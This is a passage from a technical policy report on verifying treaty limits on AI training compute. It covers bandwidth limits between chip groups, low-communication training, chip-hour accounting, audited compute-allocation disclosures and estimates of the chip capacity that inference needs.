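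Scher and Thiergart did the calculation for a case of this kind, with a model's successive layers spread across 128 separate groups of chips. If traffic between groups were limited to 1 megabit a second, training would run about 2,000 times more slowly than it did for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even with a hundredfold allowance for compression and similar savings. The limit's effect therefore doesn't depend on the operator dividing the work in one particular way.

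### From the fixed set to a prototype

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed limiting these connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes their "fixed set" as a group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Each chip would accept connections only from others in its set and would stop working if it detected tampering. The same paper describes an alternative in which chips would identify one another cryptographically and a regulator could raise or lower the number allowed to connect.

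Both designs need new security features in the chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing data centres by putting the restriction in the network equipment, where inspectors and cameras can watch it. They based their numbers on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Each group needed about 131 GB a second in each direction to exchange gradients during training, but would need only about 85 KB a second to serve the model. They suggested a limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) a second. The model would take 75 days to load at that speed, so they also proposed a physical switch that occasionally restores full speed, for example once every 48 hours.

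Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version and published it in July 2026. Their cluster had two nodes with two Nvidia A100s each, joined by an ordinary Ethernet cable, and a program on each node reported the traffic. For training, they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across both nodes. For serving, they tested text, images and short videos.

| Work | Traffic between the nodes |
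|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2–3 GB a second |
| Serving text | about 10 KB a second |
| Serving images, at the peaks | about 700 KB a second |
| Low-communication training, at the peaks | 150–200 MB a second |

They proposed a limit of 1 MB a second, eight times Scher and Thiergart's. All the serving work stayed below it once the models had loaded. Image generation came close to the limit at only one request every two seconds, so a large group that generates images for the public would probably need a higher one. Scher and Thiergart had foreseen this problem and thought most groups might have to serve text only.

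The experiment supports the basic claim about training and serving, but it was an easy test. The text model ran on a single node, so its internal traffic never crossed the cable the researchers were measuring. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production services use dozens of chips across many nodes, and that the experiment left out common ways of making serving more efficient.

In these experiments too, the training runs labeled as violations continued the training of existing small models, which the MIRI draft would allow at that size. Like the single-chip classifiers, an alarm based on this traffic goes off for lawful training.

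### Low-communication training

Copies of a model can train without exchanging gradients after every step. In low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy for many steps, and the groups then average the changes. DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023) is the best-known version.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a training run in which the nodes exchanged data every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to roughly 100 GB, with almost none between exchanges. Their monitor still flagged the run, because each exchange produced a burst far above anything in the serving tests. This was one run of one standard method, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would catch an operator who adapts to it.

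*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a more sceptical assessment of fixed sets. It cites later DeepMind work that also cut the necessary bandwidth by two orders of magnitude with comparable results, and predicts that fixed sets will quickly lose their value as such methods improve.

Scher and Thiergart allowed for this when they chose their limit, assuming that an operator might make the exchanges a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent. That would reduce the requirement for the Llama model from 131 GB a second to 13 MB a second. This is a rough estimate, because the studies of less frequent exchanges had trained models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the evidence for smaller exchanges came from fine-tuning. A limit of 1 megabit a second would still slow such a run about a hundredfold, but a limit of 1 megabyte a second would slow it only about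 thirteenfold.

### Limits and meters

A meter protects only if someone responds to its alarm, whereas a limit slows traffic automatically. In the DiLoCo test, the meter raised an alarm over both forms of training, but a hard limit would have slowed one far more than the other. At 1 MB a second, the 10 TB of traffic from ordinary training would have taken almost four months to transfer, while the 100 GB from low-communication training would have taken a little over a day. For a model this small, the limit would have done little to hinder low-communication training, so protection would have depended mainly on the alarm.

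But the alarm depends on accurate readings, and the prototype's monitor runs as software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to deceive. It also covers only the connections they used in their tests. For now, they recommend it as a way for companies to build confidence within one country, and say it wouldn't withstand a state adversary.

A physical limit avoids false readings, but inspectors have to establish that the throttled cable is the only path for data out of the group. Scher and Thiergart point out that about 500 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone connection, could be enough for some distributed training. They suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

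Where to put the limit is also unsettled. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that management software can monitor the whole cluster but is easy to tamper with, while chips and switches can monitor only the devices directly connected to them. It suggests encrypting everything that leaves a chip and controlling who receives the keys. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another developer, Amodo, has built a limiter for single server trays that runs on a separate network processor.

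Hardware failures complicate any permanent grouping of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a large training run that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. The developers traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults. Inspectors would have to supervise replacements without leaving a national service short of chips.

### Models that spread over many machines

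Serving needs little traffic between copies of a model, but one copy can occupy many chips. *PipeSwift* (2026) describes spreading the experts of a large model over many nodes as the de facto standard for large-scale serving. Every token then travels to the chips that hold its experts and back, layer after layer.

*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) calculates traffic of 117 to 235 GB a second for each chip in a 64-chip example. At that rate, a single serving chip would exchange more data than a whole training node does by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rounded figure. High traffic is therefore a sign of training only if the verifier measures it at a boundary that encloses a complete copy of the model.

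The required size of the enclosed group depends on how efficiently the state wants to serve models. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a 671-billion-parameter model on only 16 chips in two nodes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's own service uses units of 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. The paper's own system joins 384 Huawei chips in one fast network and spreads the experts of DeepSeek-R1 over 320 processor dies.

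The edge of an existing rack is a convenient place for the boundary. *Technical Options* describes an Nvidia rack in which a fast internal network connects all 72 chips, while separate network cards link the rack to others. A verifier could throttle the links between racks without slowing the network inside each one, but a service built like DeepSeek's would not fit within one rack. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) finds that larger fast networks consistently improve serving when prefill and decode run on separate chips, so operators have a commercial reason to ask for larger groups of chips on a fast network.

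### Moving cached prompts

Running prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (generating the answer) on separate chips creates another kind of traffic. During prefill, the model stores intermediate results for every token, known as the key-value cache, which must then be sent to the decode chips. *Mooncake* (2024) describes an early system that separated the two phases and pooled the caches of many machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls the separation standard for large services.

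The cache is far bigger than the text. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) reports that the cache for about 4,000 tokens is 1.3 GB for Llama 3 70B and 0.27 GB for DeepSeek-V3. The tokens themselves would take up about 8 KB. If the cache were sent at 1 MB a second, users would wait 22 minutes for the first word of the answer from Llama and four and a half minutes from DeepSeek.

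*Prefill-as-a-Service* measured between 0.8 and 60 gigabits (100 MB to 7.5 GB) of cache a second from each server of eight H200s, depending on the model and prompt length. For 512 chips reading 32,000-token prompts, the required bandwidth ranged from 170 gigabits to 3.8 terabits a second.

Even the lowest of these figures is more than seven times the 13 MB a second that Scher and Thiergart estimated for low-communication training. A verifier who raised the limit enough to let cached prompts move between groups would therefore also leave enough bandwidth for such training.

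Newer model designs shrink the cache, but not nearly enough. The smallest cache in *Topology-Aware Data Movement*, for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, is 0.12 GB for the same number of tokens and would still take two minutes to transfer.

The state could instead keep each conversation's prefill, decode and cache inside one group. It would have to send each user's follow-up questions to the same group, and reprocess the conversation if the cache was no longer there. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) simulated a milder version, in which each conversation stays with the same decode machines. The cache was missing from those machines' memory in 7.6 per cent of turns. Reprocessing those conversations would require extra computation but no traffic between groups.

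This preserves the assumption behind interconnect limits, but it requires larger groups and makes the service less flexible. A group with one DeepSeek prefill unit and one DeepSeek decode unit would need 176 chips, more than the 128 that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

Larger and faster groups also need more bandwidth for ordinary text. At 10,000 tokens a second per chip, 176 chips would need 3.5 MB a second and 384 chips would need 7.7 MB. Scher and Thiergart's much lower figure came from a different model that processed about 300 tokens a second per chip. Unless the text is compressed, the largest groups need more than half the bandwidth estimated for low-communication training. Ordinary training would still stand out, because it needs thousands of times more bandwidth.

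### How much training fits inside a group

A limit on traffic between groups of chips does not prevent training within a single group. The table shows how long a single isolated group of the reference chips would need to reach each threshold at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Group | Chips | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, as in *Think Before You Grid-Search* | 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
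| One Nvidia rack | 72 | 40 days | 13 months | 110 years |
| Pod proposed by Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 23 days | 7 months | 62 years |
| One DeepSeek prefill unit and one decode unit | 176 | 16 days | 5 months | 45 years |
| As many chips as the Huawei system | 384 | 8 days | 11 weeks | 21 years |

Even the largest group couldn't realistically reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. Every group in the table could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training, and all but the smallest could pass the general ceiling in little more than a year. The verifier wouldn't see any unusual traffic at the boundary, because the gradients would never cross it.

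Lawful projects also benefit from this. AI Singapore's SEA-LION v4.8 runs used 32 chips each, so they could take place inside one group without special permission. Llama 3.3 Swallow took about 98,000 chip-hours on 256 chips. A group of 128 could do the same work in 32 days, assuming equal efficiency, but that run would exceed the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling. The network limit would apply to both projects in the same way.

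### Exempt zones for fine-tuning

The limit on bandwidth between groups of chips also restricts a state that wants to do lawful fine-tuning on more chips than one group contains. Updating all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model produces 140 GB of gradients per step, which would take 39 hours to cross a link at 1 MB a second. Lawful fine-tuning across groups, like a forbidden training run, needs bandwidth to exchange gradients.

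LoRA needs much less traffic between chips. If it trains 0.2 per cent of the same model's parameters, each exchange takes less than five minutes, and a job of 500 steps could finish in about two days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that their limit may not work against LoRA or reinforcement learning and leave both for later research.

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be generating answers, which pass through the limit easily because they are text. The groups of chips that generate them need new parameters from time to time, and sending all the parameters takes as long as sending a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart warn that limits would be much less effective if generating training data became most of the cost of training.

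For full fine-tuning across groups, the state would need an exempt zone with a fixed number of normally connected chips. A zone of 512 reference chips could repeat the Llama 3.3 Swallow run in eight days and would need over 15 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But it would pass 10²³ FLOP in less than six days and 10²⁴ in eight weeks, so the verifier would have to follow individual runs under the MIRI draft.

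Inspectors would first have to confirm that the zone contains only the declared chips and that its links to the serving groups remain limited. The occasional full-speed connections for loading models need supervision too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the weights are permitted before passing them on.

Inside the zone, the verifier can't tell from traffic whether a training run is lawful. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining work into checking that the declared training produced the declared models and checking that no chip time went into anything else. Taps that record the content of the traffic could help with both, if the verifier can analyse it securely. For each run, the verifier would need the starting weights, the approval and the total compute, including compute used in earlier runs on the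 same model.

The total also has to include work done outside the zone. A 1 MB/s link can carry half a million tokens of generated answers per second from the serving groups. If the zone uses those answers for reinforcement learning, the compute used to generate them counts as part of the training run.

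## Chip accounts: matching installed chip-hours to declared uses

Enforcing a limit on training compute requires a total for each run, and the obvious source is the operator's own records. Compute accounting tests whether those records cover everything the fleet did. In Scher and Thiergart's description, a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Baker and colleagues add an external check. Power meters or similar sensors estimate how much computing was done, and the declared work has to add up to that total.

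### The balance

Suppose a site has N chips and the account covers T hours. Then

N × T = S + F + E + I + D + R,

where S is the chip-hours spent on serving, F on fine-tuning and continued pretraining, E on research experiments, I on standing idle and D on failures and repairs. R is the residual, the chip-hours that no verified declaration explains.

An operator can always declare figures that add up, so the verifier should subtract only the hours it can confirm. The table shows a 30-day account for the reference fleet, with declarations and margins of error invented for illustration.

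| Term | Declared (million chip-hours) | Margin of error | Confirmed (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 46.8 | 10% | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.6 | 5% | 3.4 |
| Experiments | 3.6 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Idle time | 14.4 | 5% | 13.7 |
| Failures | 3.6 | 10% | 3.2 |
| Total | 72.0 | | 65.3 |

The declared uses account for all the installed chip-hours, but the verifier still has 6.7 million unexplained chip-hours, or 9 per cent of the month's total. Honest mistakes in the five terms would partly cancel out, but an operator hiding a run would overstate all five, so the verifier has to add their margins of error together. Serving contributes 70 per cent of the unexplained chip-hours because it is the largest item.

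### Evidence for each term

Serving leaves plenty of records, such as customers' access keys, token counts and stored answers. Most of the error probably comes from converting tokens into chip-hours, which depends on the model and the software. A verifier can also ask for proof that the declared model produced the answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that cryptographically proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, the overhead was about 72 times per GPU, so a national service could prove only a small sample of its replies. The proof also doesn't establish how long the chips took, so an operator could still overstate the hours.

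For fine-tuning, the operator can hand over the code, the data and the weights from before and after, and the verifier can repeat part of the job on trusted chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines this kind of recomputation with network taps. A match is good evidence that the job took place, but the declared hours may still be too high. At 40 per cent utilisation, AI Singapore's larger SEA-LION v4.8 run would have taken about 1,700 chip-hours instead of 6,000. Nothing suggests that AI Singapore used the other 4,300 for anything else, but a hostile operator could use a gap like that to hide other work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a given cluster could reach on a given job as an unsolved problem.

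Experiments are harder to check because there are many of them, they vary a lot, and they often don't produce a model that anyone keeps. The verifier can re-run some if the operator saved the code and data, but there may be no published model, users or bills to compare with the declaration. The table therefore gives experiments the widest margin.

Idle time should be easier to verify, because an idle chip draws little power and Kimpson's single-chip check rarely flagged it. Repeating the check across a fleet would require outside sensors on every chip the operator declares idle, or on a sample the operator can't predict. The chip's own records are a poor substitute because, as Saleh K. notes, even the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

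Failures use up chip-hours in two ways. Chips sit idle while technicians repair their machine, and repair records and replaced parts can confirm those lost hours. Training then resumes from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps lost since then. The chips work at full power during this repetition without advancing the run, and only the training log distinguishes the repeated steps from new work. A cheating state could also pass off anomalies as malfunctions. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that this would weaken deterrence, but that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation.

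### What a complete account can prove

The verifier can turn the residual into an upper limit on secret training. With p for a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and u for utilisation, the residual could have supplied at most

C = 3,600 × R × p × u.

For the example, that is 3,600 × (6.7 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Those chips cannot have performed a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP that month, but they could easily have performed one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's general ceiling.

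A signature can't support such a claim by itself. If a detector raises no alarm, there may have been no prohibited training, or the operator may have disguised it in a way the detector misses. The account avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising what the unexplained chip-hours were used for. The verifier assumes that they all went into a single prohibited run and checks whether they would have been enough for a frontier-scale one.

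The verifier has to assume the worst case throughout. Forty per cent utilisation is typical, but a skilled operator might reach 50 per cent, which raises the limit in the example to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run can also last longer than the accounting period. At 40 per cent, the same residual would add up to 10²⁶ FLOP in ten and a half months, so the verifier has to carry the residual forward for as long as a run could plausibly last.

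Permitted training makes the test stricter. An operator could use unexplained hours to prolong a declared run, so for every declared model the verifier has to show that

declared compute + C < the limit.

Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 11,000 chip-hours below the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling. The whole reference fleet supplies that many chip-hours in seven minutes, and no realistic fleet-wide account is accurate to within seven minutes of fleet time a month. For lawful runs close to a ceiling, the verifier would therefore need evidence about the model itself, such as re-execution from the declared starting weights to the final ones.

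The accounting also depends on N. If the state keeps another 5,000 chips in an unlisted building, the account of the listed chips still balances, but the claim that no forbidden run took place may be false. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore requires auditors to establish both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that no compute is hidden from them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) makes a similar distinction between compliance and comprehensiveness. Baker and colleagues also treat accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks.

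### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would build the inventory by following chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while distributed training can spread a single run across many small sites. The verifier would first locate the existing chips, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keep them under observation.

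The simplest way to track chips is for inspectors to visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think states could start doing this immediately if they gave inspectors access. The alternative is to check each chip's location remotely. Servers around the world would measure how quickly the chip answers a signed message, and the delay limits how far away it can be. This needs fewer visits but relies on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection before this method is used.

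They also warn against setting the minimum size for inspected sites too high. Under a prohibition, a state has a reason to split a secret training run across several sites, so even sites with around 5,000 chips may matter. The inventory also has to track chips through sales, repairs and scrapping, or a chip written off as broken could be used elsewhere.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. This seems right for the amount at a declared site but optimistic for the allocation, at least against a hostile state, because present chips don't keep trustworthy records of their use.

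American policy in late 2026 focused more on who could use chips than on publicly counting them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting data-centre capacity to Chinese entities, which had long rented chips elsewhere in Asia. After the November elections, Wiblin argued in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that both parties probably had majorities for stronger export controls and for law enforcement against chip smuggling, but these were still only options for Congress.

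Measures like these make it harder for chips to disappear on the way to a buyer, but they don't give a treaty verifier a current list of every chip and its user. The American duty to report very large clusters would have supplied part of that list, but it ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Knowing where chips are isn't enough either, because developers can train models on chips rented in another country. A state's account therefore has to include the capacity its developers rent abroad.

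### Dean and Larsen's audit scheme

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a chip account for AI companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they call for companies to slow AI progress by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. Companies would demonstrate the change through regular, independently audited reports called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

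The company starts by logging every job. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of GPU and the time window, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and the jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | customer's key, model, tokens, whether the exchange feeds into training |
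| Inference inside the company | key, model, tokens, whether it feeds into training, R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | owner, model, tokens, the work it monitors |

The log also keeps transcripts of inference, except where the company has agreed not to retain the data.

Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then divide the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work is anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also serves safety. It includes testing algorithms, preparing data, training better models and running any internal inference that supports these. The company estimates idle compute separately, counting spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

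In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19 per cent for serving customers, 4 per cent for safeguard classifiers (which look for misuse) and 4 per cent for other R&D, and leaves 7 per cent idle. The remaining 2 per cent serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on, so counting it as capabilities R&D brings that share to 66 per cent.

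The company might publish these shares every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. The auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to have legal consequences, first through the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53 and later through financial disclosures or direct regulation.

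Dean and Larsen's diagram of the scheme marks seven attacks, five on the logging and two on the later steps that turn the log into a public disclosure. They single out those two, external compute and misclassified capabilities work, because a company trying to make its figures look good can do both without outright lying. Lifland gives a related example, in which a company uses another company's publicly available models to do its AI research. Dean and Larsen also warn of dishonest executives and of conspiracies that a company's leaders know nothing about.

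Larsen and Dean (2026) judge the baseline method not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, so it deserves less weight than an experimentally measured error rate. They say on their blog that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

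The disclosure gives its categories as shares of total compute. If the 6 per cent is also a share of the total, it equals 6,000 chips in the reference fleet. Those chips could pass the MIRI draft's general ceiling in five days but would need 16 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the 6 per cent is a share of capabilities compute alone, which is 66 per cent of the total, it equals about 4,000 chips, which would need a week to pass the ceiling and two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In either case, an audit this accurate could help enforce a high limit but not the MIRI draft's ceiling.

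An error of 6 per cent may be large even for Dean and Larsen's own purpose. They consider a 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute. If the error is 6 percentage points, a company that reports 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, or 1.4 times the cap.

A more basic problem for a state using the scheme to show compliance with a training limit is that even a perfectly accurate disclosure would not distinguish lawful continued pretraining in a national language from a forbidden run. Both make a model more capable, so both belong in the capabilities category.

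### When the account balances but the labels are wrong

Anthropic's IPO filing contains an account of this kind, in dollars instead of chip-hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The three amounts add up to the total, but the largest combines everything from small experiments to the biggest training run. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so an outsider can't assign particular chips to particular work.

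A treaty account would need finer labels, some of which depend on facts that can't be determined from chip-hours. Suppose a state declares three fine-tuning jobs on an older 70-billion-parameter model, one each for hospitals, courts and schools, each using 4 × 10²² FLOP. If all three start from the original weights, they are separate adaptations, and each is lawful under the MIRI draft if approved. If each starts where the last one ended, they form one run of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the post-training ceiling. The jobs use the same number of chip-hours either way, so the account balances in both cases.

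Experiments raise a similar question when a developer starts a small trial, likes the results and lets it continue until it becomes the main run. The operator honestly logged the hours before that decision as an experiment, but they also contributed to the final model. The agreement would need a rule for moving them to the run's total afterwards.

Small experiments can matter even when correctly labeled. Lifland argues that if an agreement delays only training runs, better algorithms will accumulate unused and could cause a sudden jump in capability once a large run is allowed. A limit on single runs doesn't prevent this, because each experiment can stay far below it. Dean and Larsen include experiments in their capabilities category, but admit that the category's boundary is hard to define. They think the exact definition matters little as long as non-capabilities compute can't be used to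 make large capability gains. Definitions matter more under a numerical ceiling, because the label determines which run's total each chip-hour counts toward.

An operator could also generate text for users this month and decide next month to train on it. *notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests letting owners run unlimited inference on an approved list of models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, but notes that this might not be safe if the answers make very good training data. Dean and Larsen's log has an entry for such reuse, but someone would have to update it after the fact, and the verifier would need to trace the text into the training data to check it.

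A rule that allowed only inference would avoid many of these disputes, though it wouldn't suit a state with a right to fine-tune. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes, as one option, a temporary pause that could require companies to use all their compute for inference. The account then wouldn't need separate labels for fine-tuning and experiments.

Records of the weights would resolve some of the ambiguity. The operator could register a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights at the start and end of every training job, including experiments. The verifier could then link the jobs into a family tree and add up the compute along each branch. In the example of the three fine-tuning jobs, the tree would show either three short branches or one long one. The operator could still register false fingerprints, so the verifier would have to re-run samples of the training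 to confirm that the declared job leads from one set of weights to the next.

The tree would also omit connections that don't pass through weights. When a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, a practice called distillation, the new model can start from random weights and still benefit from the older model's training. The agreement would have to specify whether the new model's total includes any of the compute used to train the older model, or only the compute used to generate the answers.

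## Records from deployed services: how much capacity declared inference needs

Inference probably uses more chips than any other work in a national fleet, and an operator would naturally declare it in tokens. The verifier has to convert those tokens into chip-hours to judge whether the service needs all the chips assigned to it. Companies and benchmark groups have published enough figures since 2025 to test this conversion.

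### From tokens to chip-hours

A chip reads prompts faster than it writes answers, so prompt tokens and output tokens need separate rates. Let P be the prompt tokens and O the output tokens in the declared period, v and w the number of each that one chip processes in an hour, and b the share of the time that the serving chips are busy. Then

chip-hours = (P / v + O / w) / b.

Suppose a state declares ten trillion output tokens a day. Ignoring prompts and idle time, that is 116 million tokens a second. If each chip generates 10,000 tokens a second, the service needs about 11,600 chips, a ninth of the reference fleet. If each generates 1,000, it needs about 116,000 chips, more than the whole fleet. A verifier who accepted the higher rate would find 88,000 chips without a declared use, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days, while one who accepted the lower rate would find none.

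Whether the verifier should divide by b depends on how the rate was measured. Benchmarks usually measure chips under full load, so the verifier has to divide their rates by b to account for idle time. A rate averaged over a day of real service already includes idle time, so dividing it by b would count that time twice, in the operator's favour.

### What determines the rate

The table compares measured rates in tokens per second per chip. The tests differ in other ways from row to row, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

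| What changes | Slower case | Faster case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, on Nvidia's GB300 chip | 259 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 8,064 (DeepSeek-R1) | 31 |
| Speed for each user | 200 (at 260 tokens a second) | 5,900 (at 25 tokens a second) | 30 |
| Chip, running DeepSeek-R1 | 556 (H200) | 2,907 (GB300) | 5.2 |
| Software, DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | 2,907 | 8,064 (six months later) | 2.8 |
| Network, running Kimi K2.5 | 4,021 | 12,587 (rack-scale) | 3.1 |

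The figures for models, chips and software come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, as NVIDIA reported them in 2025 and 2026. MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, did not verify the H200 result. The figures for user speed come from SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX Articles*, and SemiAnalysis also measured the effect of the network.

A model's total size is a poor guide to how much computing capacity it needs for inference. DeepSeek-R1 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but far fewer are active for each token. If a declaration gave the number of tokens but not the model, an estimate of the capacity needed could therefore be wrong by a factor of 31 on the same chip.

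Batch size, the number of requests that a chip decodes together, matters almost as much. Larger batches produce more tokens per chip, but each user waits longer for the next token. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 output tokens a second from an H20 server handling one request at a time, and 4,670 per server in a configuration designed for throughput.

An operator chooses the batch size largely based on how fast it wants answers to appear. According to SemiAnalysis, Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast services whose decode software handles one request per server. A state might want the same for live speech, and this part of its service would occupy many chips while producing few tokens. The verifier can at least check the promised speed by using the service as an ordinary customer.

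Long prompts reduce the rate because their key-value caches fill the memory, leaving room for fewer conversations. Wccftech reports a peak of only 226 tokens a second per GB300 for DeepSeek with long prompts. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that the same GPU memory holds 128 conversations if the software reserves space for 8,000 tokens each, but only 16 if it reserves space for 64,000. Operators commonly reserve the larger space for every request, although 95 per cent of requests in the Microsoft Azure data the paper cites would fit in the smaller one. An honest operator can therefore need several times as many chips as a well-tuned service would.

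Caching, by contrast, reduces the processing a prompt needs. If a user asks several questions about one long document, the chips need to process it only once. SemiAnalysis is preparing a benchmark from recorded sessions with coding agents, in which the median prompt has 140,000 tokens and up to 99.2 per cent of a typical prompt could come from the cache. A 140,000-token prompt with that share cached would require the chips to process only about 1,100 new tokens.

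How tokens are counted also matters, because an operator could truthfully report different rates for the same test. In one SemiAnalysis test, a server with eight chips gave its single user 340 tokens a second, or about 43 per chip. SemiAnalysis also gives a total of 160 tokens a second per chip for this test, apparently because the total includes the prompt.

Software changes faster than chips. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers increased the speed of DeepSeek-V4 on AMD chips more than a hundredfold within 26 days. A state that adopted a new model in its first week could need far more chips than it would need to run the same service a month later.

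### DeepSeek's 24 hours

DeepSeek published an unusually complete account of its service on 1 March 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025). Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures, which cover 24 hours at the end of February and all requests from DeepSeek's website, app and programming interface:

- The service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at the peak, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips.
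- Users sent 608 billion prompt tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache.
- The models generated 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user.
- A server handled about 73,700 prompt tokens a second during prefill, including cached ones, or generated about 14,800 output tokens a second during decode.

Dividing the tokens by these rates gives 2,292 server-hours for prefill and 3,153 for decode, a total of 5,445. Multiplying the reported average number of servers by 24 hours gives 5,442. DeepSeek probably calculated the rates from the same day's records, so the close match shows only that the reported figures are consistent with each other.

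A fairer test uses rates that someone else measured. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an attempt to match DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s, which have the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as H800s. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each eight-chip server processed 52,300 prompt tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens a second. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports corresponding rates of 16,500 and 5,700 for H20 servers at Ant Group, a Chinese company, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. The table applies both sets of rates to DeepSeek's traffic, assuming that the benchmarks used no cached prompts.

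| Rates used | Server-hours, if cached prompts cost nothing | Server-hours, if they cost as much as new ones |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, on H100s | 3,510 | 5,320 |
| Ant Group, on H20s | 12,700 | 18,400 |
| DeepSeek's reported total, on H800s | 5,442 | 5,442 |

With the H100 rates, the estimate is 36 or 2 per cent too low, depending on how the verifier treats cached prompts. The 2 per cent error is small mostly by luck, because two larger errors nearly cancel. Counting cached prompts as if they were processed in full overstates prefill time by about 940 server-hours, while using the benchmark's faster decode rate understates decode time by about 1,060. DeepSeek's decode was probably slower because its conversations were longer, with almost 5,000 tokens in memory for each output token.

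A verifier who assumed that cached prompts took no computation would have wrongly suspected that about 650 of DeepSeek's 1,814 serving chips (36 per cent) were doing something other than serving. The chip account for the reference fleet used an invented margin of 10 per cent for serving. A margin of 36 per cent would leave 16.7 million chip-hours of serving unexplained each month, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over four months. A 10 per cent margin therefore looks optimistic unless the verifier has good records of prompt lengths and cached tokens.

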